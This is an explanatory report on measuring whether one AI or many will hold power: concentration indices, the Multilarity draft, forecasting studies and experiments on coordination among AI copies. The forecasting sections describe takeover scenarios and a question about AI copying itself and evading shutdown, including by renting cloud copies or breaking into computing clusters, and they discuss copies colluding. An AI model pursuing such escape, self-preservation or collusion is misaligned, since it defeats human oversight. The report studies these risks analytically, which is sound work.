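| Artificial Analysis, general index (1–7 November) | Google, 60 | Anthropic, 59 |
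| Artificial Analysis, coding agents (28 October) | Anthropic, 62 | Google, 59 |

A model can rank first on a general index without leading most of its evaluations. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's model came first in only four of the index's nine evaluations. On a separate test of office work, it lost to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

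All these figures leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Carbon first when only selected users had access to it, but a model that no outsider can run isn't ranked. A developer could lead by two months in public and by a year in private, or trail in public because it keeps its best model for its own research.

### Shares of computing power, revenue and usage

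A developer's share of the world's AI computing power is a better indicator of what it could do next, but the share depends on whether we count the computing power it owns or the computing power it uses. Suppose a cloud company owns 50 of the world's 100 units, rents 30 of them to a rival developer, and uses the other 20 itself. Its share is 50% by ownership and 20% by use. Ownership might matter more in a crisis, because the owner could try to cut the rival off.

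Revenue is the best-documented measure, since listed companies have to file audited accounts. But a company that also sells advertising or cloud services may not report revenue from its AI models separately. If one company sells access to another's model, both may count the same payment as revenue.

A developer's share of revenue can be very different from its share of usage. IT之家 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, and Gemini 4 Neon at $1.50 and $7.50. If customers used both models equally at these prices, Anthropic would receive 84% of the combined revenue. Usage is also harder to count. Developers know how much text their own servers process, but nobody has a complete record of how much people use downloaded models.

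### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000, for a market with only one. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

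Arena's web development list for 16 to 22 November makes a convenient example. OpenAI had four of the top ten places, Anthropic three, Google two and Alibaba one. Treating places as shares gives

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the top two merged, the index would be

70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400.

A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' shares, here 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI. The merger reduces that number from 3.3 to 1.9.

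The example also shows that the result depends heavily on which share is measured. OpenAI had the most places, but Anthropic had the first three. On the text list, Google had the first three places and Anthropic had six of the other seven, mostly with older models.

The HHI also can't distinguish two equal rivals from one dominant company. Two developers with 50% shares give an HHI of 5,000, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. A question about one developer pulling ahead should therefore also ask for the largest share.

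### The Multilarity draft

*The Multilarity* (Reilly, 2026) adapts measures of this kind to AI systems. The "Multilarity" is a condition in which intelligence as a whole grows at a superhuman rate but no single agent, model, operator or line of descent holds the lead. Reilly presents it as a design target and makes no forecast.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. This draft is an individual's submission, not an adopted standard. No working group has taken it up, and it expires on 31 January 2027.

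Reilly counts "loci", meaning places where someone exercises and retains capability. Two systems are separate loci only if they differ in most of seven respects: model lineage, training data, reinforcement history, control, custody of cryptographic keys, legal jurisdiction and hardware. A new brand name or web address isn't enough. The Capability Concentration Ratio (CCR) is then

CCR = capability of the largest locus / total capability of all loci.

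The ratio runs from 1/*n*, when *n* loci are equal, to 1, which Reilly calls an effective singleton. Because nobody agrees on how to measure capability, Reilly requires calculating the ratio for at least two independent proxies.

The Multilarity Index (MI) combines the CCR with three other measures:

MI = w₁(1 − CCR) + w₂ norm(LD) + w₃ norm(DHL) + w₄ AR.

Lineage diversity (LD) is the effective number of independent model families. It equals 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, which is the inverse of the HHI, calculated for families instead of companies. The divergence half-life (DHL) is the time it takes for the difference in behaviour between two loci to halve. Absorption resistance (AR) is the fraction of participants that others can't take over and that can leave their arrangements with others. The *w* terms are weights, and "norm" means rescaling a number to between 0 and 1. An index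 of 0 is supposed to mean a singleton, and an index of 1 the greatest plurality that anyone can verify.

Reilly doesn't specify how to do the rescaling, and this makes a big difference. The draft's sample record has a CCR of 0.41, an LD of 3.2, a DHL of 210 days, an AR of 0.63 and weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The terms that need no rescaling contribute

0.3 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.177 + 0.126 = 0.303.

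The other two terms can add from 0 to 0.5, so the same record could have an index from 0.30 to 0.80. The record gives 0.58. A forecasting question would need to specify the formula and choose a threshold. Reilly deliberately leaves out a threshold because a target would encourage companies to fake independence.

### Can anyone observe the inputs?

The CCR needs a quantity that can be meaningfully divided into shares. Scores on leading evaluations, one of the proxies Reilly suggests, often can't be. In November, the best text models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and Moonshot scored 1527, 1511, 1506 and 1488 on Arena, which gives Google 25% of their total. But only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful, so the operators could subtract 1480 from every score without changing any prediction, and Google's share would rise to 42%. Reilly's other suggestions, shares of computing volume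 and of completed agent actions, don't have this problem, but most of the data are private.

Reilly accepts that nobody can calculate lineage diversity unless developers disclose what they built their models from. Many keep their training data secret, but some disclose which model they started from. Abacus.AI's model on LiveBench, for example, was a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and scored slightly higher than the original. The two companies are separate competitors in Kalshi's market, but their models would probably count as one lineage.

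Outsiders could estimate the divergence half-life by giving two models the same prompts every month. However, similarity between models from different developers is hard to interpret, and developers replace their models often. Absorption resistance is the hardest input to observe. Reilly wants reviewers to attempt takeovers in a controlled setting, which requires the participants' consent, and a government or leading developer is unlikely to give it for the systems that matter most.

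Even perfect data would leave a gap because, as Reilly notes, the framework would not detect participants who meet every condition but collude to behave as one.

### Concentration and control

Concentration among developers isn't sufficient for a singleton, because a company can dominate a market without being able to overrule anybody. In the supplier test world, one firm's model does 60% of the world's work, so the HHI is at least 3,600. But the firm obeys the courts, and governments can shut its model down.

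A singleton doesn't require concentration among developers either. In the one-state world, a government controls a dozen models. If separate developers made them and each did an equal share of the work, the HHI would be about 833. An analyst who used the index to identify singletons would wrongly pick the supplier world and miss the one-state world.

Reilly's stricter way of counting doesn't fully solve this. The government's models could differ in four of the seven respects: lineage, training data, reinforcement history and hardware. By a simple majority they would then be separate loci, even though they all answer to the same government. The pact world would also look plural, because several AIs with different makers share the work.

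The ruler world is even harder to detect from market data. An AI that concentrates on keeping control might have no customers, no revenue and no place on any leaderboard. Control can also change while market shares stay the same. If a state took over four rival developers and left their products on sale, the HHI would still be 3,000 when calculated by brand, but 10,000 when calculated by owner.

Of these measures, the lead in months is most clearly connected to a takeover, because it limits how long a leader could act before a rival was ready. If the lead grew from two months to two years, forecasters would have good reason to raise their probability of a singleton. A merger that raised the HHI to 5,400 would be weaker evidence, unless it also left the remaining rivals further behind.

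## The Forecasting Research Institute's trees of near-term questions

Two forecasters might agree that a longer lead for one developer makes a singleton more likely, but disagree about how much it should change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has developed a way to measure the size of that change. The institute has applied this method to forecasts of human extinction, but the same arithmetic works for any distant outcome.

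### Distant and unpayable outcomes

Someone who forecasts in 2026 whether there will be a singleton in 2050 has to wait 24 years for the result. Forecasters learn much sooner how accurate they were if the question resolves within a year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40% within the year, and it reached 40.7%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median forecast was 62%, but the result was 82%.

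Nobody knows whether people who forecast well over a year also do well over decades. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's main study of the method, notes that most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years.

Bets on a singleton have another problem. A singleton might seize everyone's property, or it might make everyone so rich that a few dollars no longer matter. Either way, a person who bet on it would win something almost worthless. Suppose a trader gives a singleton a 30% chance and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much in a world with one. A share that costs *q* dollars and pays $1 on Yes gains 1 − *q* if the singleton appears and loses *q* if it doesn't, so the trader breaks even when

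0.3 × 0.1 × (1 − *q*) = 0.7 × *q*,

which gives a price of about 4 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would think a singleton very unlikely.

A sceptic could instead pay the believer now and get a larger sum back if no singleton has appeared by the deadline. That solves the payment problem, provided the two still trust each other decades later, but they have to wait just as long to find out who was right. To avoid that wait, the institute looks for questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change the distant forecast.

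### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would greatly raise this probability. They chose the best event, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and usually did the same for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and gives a probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

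An hour-long interview leaves little time to write resolution criteria, so a separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions. The writers considered several versions of each and looked for cases in which a version would wrongly resolve Yes or No. One interviewee had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI took away many people's control of their lives in some important administrative area, and the response was inadequate. The writers replaced this with five tests, and meeting any one of them by 2030 would be enough. In one, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. In another, they restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months.

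These thresholds make the question much easier to resolve, but they also change it. They leave out the condition that the response be inadequate. They also don't exclude systems that follow a government's orders, so the question could resolve Yes if officials used AI to enforce an internet shutdown, even if no AI acted on its own.

### Value of information

A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely and has to change the forecast. Value of information combines the two. Write *U* for the distant outcome and *c* for the indicator. A forecaster gives the probability of *U*, the probability of *c*, and the probability of *U* if *c* happens. The probability of *U* if *c* doesn't happen then follows:

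P(*U* | not *c*) = (P(*U*) − P(*c*) × P(*U* | *c*)) / (1 − P(*c*)).

Take a forecaster who gives a singleton a 30% chance. The indicator might be that one developer is a year ahead of all others by 2030, or a threshold on one of the other concentration measures. The forecaster gives it a 20% chance, and would move to 60% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to fall to

(0.30 − 0.20 × 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.225.

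At first, many of the forecasters in the study gave answers implying that extinction and the indicator together were more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a move from *p* to *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*q* log₂(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

This is the advantage, in bits, that the forecaster expects the new forecast to have over the old one, on the same scale that Christiano proposed for the Olympiad forecasts. The move from 30% to 60% is worth 0.277 bits, and the move from 30% to 22.5% is worth 0.0204. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information:

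0.2 × 0.277 + 0.8 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0717 bits.

For comparison, an oracle that revealed whether there would be a singleton would be worth

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.881 bits.

The indicator is therefore worth 0.0717 / 0.881, or about 8.1% of the maximum. If its probability were 2% instead of 20%, with the same jump to 60%, it would be worth only 0.6% of the maximum. An indicator can also be worth nothing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a dataset from a related project, a participant with the alias Eve gave AI-caused extinction a 3% chance and a wave of serious AI cyberattacks a 15% chance, and would have kept the extinction forecast at 3% if the attacks happened.

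The formula needs a single probability for the distant outcome, and many people would find it hard to defend one. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and describes a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, and its "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who described the chance of a singleton this way would have two numbers instead of the single probability the formula needs.

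### Which questions scored best

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts judged the questions. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 16.8%. The table shows each question's average value as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people and the response doesn't help | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
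| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and safety work lags | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
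| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI arms race without a dominant actor | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether researchers could align AI. But none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and one person's answers could change the rankings. One superforecaster thought the question about voting and banking had only a 0.5% chance of resolving Yes, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That person's score for the question was 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which on its own would have put the question well down the list.

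The highest-scoring question had been eliminated by a quick filter, in which forecasters spent about a minute on each question. It was scored only because the researchers brought it back for a later survey.

The superforecasters also judged ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they judged scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions this could be chance (p = 0.10). The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%, while questions about AI films and chess scored 0.00%.

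The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. The researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity, but most of the interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, and the same eight superforecasters had supplied some of the ratings. Platform users also tend to write about events that interest them for their own sake. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions from the bottom half of the filter's rankings. They scored 0.26% and 0.02%, so an unfiltered interview question may be no better than a popular one on Metaculus.

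Indicators can overlap, so their values don't simply add up. Seven superforecasters therefore judged all 16 combinations of four high-scoring questions. They expected their average forecast of extinction to be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. By the time of this survey, however, two members had roughly quadrupled their forecasts, one from 1% to 4.2%, which helped raise the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. None of the four questions had resolved by then, so people may not be very good at predicting what will change their minds.

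### The question about an arms race

The arms race question is the closest of these to the dispute over one AI or many. It is based on an interviewee's suggestion of a race in which "no one actor comes out as clearly dominant", and it could resolve Yes by 2030 in either of two ways.

The first route is a race between states. The US and Chinese governments must each spend at least 0.5% of national output on AI research over some two-year period, the share of AI papers co-written by researchers from both countries must fall by half, and the smaller economy must be at least 70% the size of the larger. The second is a race between companies. Private investment in AI must reach 0.5% of world output, and the second most valuable technology company must be worth at least 70% as much as the first.

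Both routes use size as a proxy for power. In the one-state test world, the question would resolve Yes if two technology companies had similar market values, even though one government controlled every AI. If China matched the United States in AI but its economy was only 65% as large, the first route would fail.

The scores measure how much the question would change a forecast of extinction, and they are low because on average both groups thought an arms race would make little difference to that forecast. A question's value depends on the outcome it is supposed to predict, so this one could still be a good indicator of a singleton. Someone who wants indicators of a singleton would have to ask forecasters for new conditional probabilities.

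### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

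The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

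Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The institute found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

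A question can narrow the gap between two forecasters. For example, a believer might give a singleton a 30% chance while a sceptic gives it 2%. If some indicator occurs, the believer will move to 40% and the sceptic to 6%. If it doesn't, they will move to 15% and 1%. These numbers are consistent only if the believer gives the indicator a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. An outsider who gives it 40% expects the believer to end up at 25% on average and the sceptic at 3%, and so expects the gap to shrink from 28 points to 22.

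If all three had given the indicator the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 28 points, because people's forecasts should on average stay where they are. To narrow a disagreement in expectation, a question has to be one that the two sides expect to resolve differently. (A question on which they agree can still be informative to each of them.)

This makes ambiguous wording especially dangerous, because two people may seem to disagree about what will happen when they have only read the question differently. Pfau found this problem in the METR question, which included the criterion that AI systems could avoid being deactivated "in the wild". This could mean that an AI pays several cloud companies to run copies of itself, so that others take over if someone shuts one down. It could also mean that the AI breaks into secure private computing clusters and runs across them, which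 Pfau thought would take a team of human engineers and was much harder than the other criteria.

Pfau later wrote that the ambiguity could explain up to a tenfold difference in probabilities. In the example above, the believer's 60% might refer to the cloud version and the sceptic's 20% to the break-in. The gap would then appear to narrow even though the two had never disagreed about either event. Eight weeks of discussion may have given the participants a shared reading, but whoever resolves the question in 2030 will need more than the wording Pfau quoted.

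The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Another reader wondered whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AIs that represent their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Anyone writing a question about a singleton would need to decide whether the same cases count.

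The sceptics did not change their minds, and some readers took this as evidence against the arguments for AI risk. Others replied that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism, so their reaction was weaker evidence than that of a random group of superforecasters would have been. Both sides expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that, so a question due in 2030 can do little to settle it.

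### Concentration in the newer surveys

The institute now runs a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies would each have no more than five employees and be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert also expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee in 2025 to $20 million in 2030. These questions measure how few people a company needs rather than how few companies hold power. A thousand tiny companies worth $10 billion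 each could make the industry less concentrated.

The same survey shows how quickly a near-term question can reveal a mistaken forecast. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 solving five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggested.

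The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the panel's first survey. Repeating a question about a singleton would at least show whether opinions were changing, even if nobody could score the forecasts yet.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US economy that the institute's researchers also took part in, includes forecasts about the concentration of wealth. It collected forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and economists expected the richest 10% of households to hold 80% of household wealth by 2050. That could happen with one AI developer or fifty, since the same households might own shares in all of them.

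Two other results matter more for questions about a singleton. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected US growth of only 3.5% a year, far below the 20–30% that the Metaculus singleton question requires of the world economy. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. If the same is true of disagreement about power, better AI benchmarks won't settle much of the dispute over one AI or many. Indicators would have to track what capable systems allow their owners to do to rivals.

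### Automated question writing

The conditional trees study took more than 20 interviews, a team of writers and many hours of forecasting. Software could do some of the question writing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked whether each draft was clear, worthwhile and possible to resolve. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions.

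A human expert carefully resolved 100 of the questions and judged that three should be voided. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimated that 3.9% were unresolvable, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. The plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate might be no better than Metaculus's. These questions were also easier to keep clear, because they all resolved within about three months and had already passed a strict filter.

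All three void questions lacked the data needed to resolve them. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one. The sources named in the other two didn't publish the required information, the same fault that ruined the Metaculus question about ransomware kits. The AI resolvers voided only one of the three and resolved the others as Yes or No. They also got two ordinary questions wrong, which brought their estimated error rate to 4.9%.

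In a separate check, human forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting. The 12 with serious faults make up 8.1% of the total, about twice the estimated share that had to be voided, probably because a flawed question can often still be resolved clearly, depending on what happens.

AI might also supply the conditional forecasts, though it is unclear how good they would be. The institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the part of the institute's test in which forecasters see a market's price before they answer. By August, none of the 527 forecasters in the test had clearly beaten the price, so a model could do well there by staying close to it. A new question about what would follow if one developer gained a year's lead would have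 no price to copy.

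## Measuring whether many AI instances act as one agent

A developer with a year's lead might run a million copies of its best model at once. Those copies could follow a common plan or work for customers whose interests conflict. A question about "one AI" therefore needs a rule for whether the copies count as one AI or many. If the rule depends on how the copies behave, the question also needs a test of that behaviour.

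### Units for counting

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah, to argue that the right count depends on why you are counting. Each tree looks like an individual, because the others stay standing if you cut it down. But the trees are genetically identical and grow from a single root system, so the grove can also be counted as one organism, which at about 6,600 tons may be the largest on Earth.

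AI systems allow even more answers. Suppose a million copies of one model are running. The developer runs 600,000 of them, government A runs 250,000, and government B runs 150,000 after retraining them slightly on its own data. Users meet the copies as 40 personas. The developer and government B have agreed to act together against government A.

| Unit | Two copies count as one AI if | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
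| Pretraining run | they descend from the same initial training | 1 |
| Weights | their parameters are identical | 2 |
| Coalition | they act together towards outsiders | 2 |
| Fleet | the same organisation runs them | 3 |
| Persona | they present the same character | 40 |
| Instance | never | 1,000,000 |

Counting by weights and counting by coalition both give two groups, but the developer's copies are grouped with government A's under weights and with government B's under coalition.

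Counting instances will always give many AIs, and the number will mostly follow customer traffic. Counting pretraining runs will give one AI here even if the two governments go to war. Common origin is still worth tracking. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* argues that models with a common training history are more likely to have the same faults and similar goals, and may find it easier to coordinate. It also describes a much narrower unit, in which two actions belong to the same AI only if both follow from the same activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes). In today's models, that happens when copies of one model have read the same opening text. If a copy reads a long brief and then splits into 100 copies that each take on part of the job, the 100 share a history only up to the split.

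Counting personas probably overstates the number of separate agents. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters with the same model, tools and context but different persona descriptions. When a user wanted help giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, two characters sounded very different but gave much the same advice. However, the persona did affect how complete the factual answers were.

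Even an instance may not be the smallest useful unit. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about deciding which AI caused a harm, points out that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. Lawyers need a unit they can connect to someone who will pay for the damage. People who worry about AI welfare may need a different one. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two systems could have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

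The coalition is the best of these units for a question about who holds power, though it is also the hardest to observe. A resolver could count sets of weights from files and fleets from company records, but would need evidence of behaviour to know which copies act together.

### What models report about themselves

The easiest evidence to gather would come from asking the copies what they are. *Models differ in identity propensities*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes one experiment that gave 15 models an identity through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model then rated switching to each of seven identities on a scale from −2 to +2. An identity based on the model's weights averaged +0.59, and a complete rewording of it averaged +0.58, so the ratings seem to have depended on meaning rather than style. A self-contradictory identity,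 in which each instance was both "fully you" and a completely separate entity, averaged −1.72.

A second experiment compared six definitions of the "self" in 13 models: the current conversation, the weights, all the running instances together, the model family across versions, the character, and the model with its tools, memory and social context. On average, models that started with one of these identities picked it again 75–96% of the time. When they started with a one-line description of themselves as an AI assistant, 11 of the 13 rated the character highest.

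The collective identity, which covers all running instances, is the most relevant to a singleton, and models differed more on it than on any other. GPT-4o rated it 3.36 out of 5 from the neutral starting point. GPT-5.2 never chose to keep it, even when the researchers had assigned it. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained its later models to resist personas that spread from one conversation to another, and that this also made the collective identity less attractive.

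These reports would make a poor resolution source. For most identities, a developer could change the answer by adding a paragraph to the system prompt. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that some models prefer to keep even a contradictory identity, though the pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Copies that describe themselves as a collective may also fail to act like one. Self-descriptions could still affect behaviour, because other experiments found that the way a prompt frames a model's identity can influence how it acts.

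### The dispute between Barnett and Greenblatt

Matthew Barnett thinks AIs' ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will grow incrementally. If AI systems are moving towards unity, people should see agency become more concentrated over time, notice the harms before they become extreme, and have a chance to pull back. Barnett expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than they are. A perfectly unified coalition might form later, but it would be a problem for a world that AIs already ran.

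Barnett also doubts that copies would automatically unite. Developers will train models separately, and fine-tuning will create differences among models from the same training run. Even exact copies could have selfish aims. If each copy seeks resources for itself, they share a motive but favor different outcomes, just as genetically identical organisms can compete for food.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives several reasons to expect more unity. All of a laboratory's AIs may be offshoots of one main training run, which could plausibly give them the same values. Two AI instances come from far more similar processes than an AI and a human do. AIs may also find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. Another critic adds that a developer can send the same update to millions of copies at once, which has no equivalent in human organisations. A third points out that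 gradual progress doesn't rule out AIs eventually acting as one agent.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Barnett rejects the view that AIs won't cooperate with each other much more than with humans. Greenblatt agrees that people often overestimate how unified AIs will be at the critical time, and thinks the remaining disagreement may be one of "emphasis and quantity". Their arguments imply different expectations:

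| What to observe | Barnett's side | Greenblatt's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation among copies as models improve | A gradual rise that gives warning | Possibly high by the time AIs become dangerous |
| Copies after separate fine-tuning | Noticeably different aims | Similar aims because of their common origin |
| Copies with separate stakes | Each may protect its own | They often put a common aim first |

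An experimenter could test the last row by giving each copy its own account and letting it give up 3 units so that another copy receives 5. A copy that cares about the combined total will accept, because the total rises by 2, while one that cares only about its own account will refuse. But a generous AI would accept whoever the recipient was, so the experiment also needs recipients who are humans or AIs from other developers.

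Suppose copies accept 90% of the time for each other and 55% of the time for humans. That 35-point gap would support Greenblatt, especially if it remained after the copies were fine-tuned separately. A gap that started at 5 points and grew by a few points with each generation of models would fit Barnett's view better. Both expect some gap, so they would need to state their numerical predictions before the experiment.

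Copies might also coordinate without communicating. Kulveit argues that if one AI predicts what a similar AI will do, the prediction is also evidence about what the first AI will do. This should make it easy for copies to choose the same thing, though it is harder for them to choose different things that fit together.

### Riedl's test for groups of language models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists "emergent agency" among seven risk factors in systems with many AIs. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for a more measurable property, whether a group of models contains predictive information that its members don't contain separately.

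The test uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the information divides into four parts:

*I*(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 only if the picks differ. Knowing one pick doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both is enough to work it out, so there is 1 bit of synergy. If both agents always make the same pick and the outcome equals it, the 1 bit is redundant because either pick alone gives the outcome. If the outcome equals the first agent's pick and the second agent picks independently, the 1 bit is unique to the first agent.

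Real data provide only three quantities for working out these four parts: the information from each agent alone and from both together. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of redundancy. Say the agents carry 0.3 and 0.2 bits alone and 0.6 bits together. One common rule sets redundancy to the smaller individual figure, 0.2, and this gives

synergy = 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3 bits.

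A rule that estimated redundancy at 0.1 would lower the synergy estimate to 0.2. Riedl used the first rule as a robustness check and called it conservative for synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The equation implies the opposite, because a higher redundancy estimate raises the synergy estimate.

In the game, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are. If the target is 237, ten identical agents can never succeed, because their total is always a multiple of ten. They end up alternating between guessing 23, which is too low, and 24, which is too high. To win, the agents have to guess different numbers, for example with seven guessing 24 and three guessing 23.

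Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received the rules, along with advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. In the third condition, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

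**The measures.** Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as the state of the whole. There were three main measures:

1. The pair measure is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their joint next guesses. Riedl took the median over all pairs in the group.
2. The whole-group measure takes the information that the current group error carries about the next one and subtracts what each agent's guess carries separately. A positive score suggests synergy. But redundancy can hide it, because information that ten agents all carry is subtracted ten times. If the group error carries 0.5 bits and each of ten identical agents also carries 0.5, the score is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.
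3. The triplet measure is the information that three agents' guesses together carry about the next group error. Riedl also checked how much a triplet adds to its most informative pair.

Riedl compared the results with shuffled data to rule out chance patterns. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents, which destroyed any stable roles. Others rearranged blocks of rounds to break up longer patterns in time. Riedl also built a baseline from simple programs that follow the feedback without taking other agents into account.

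**The results.** The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group score above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Triplet information above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
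| Pair synergy with finer data and the simple-program baseline | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

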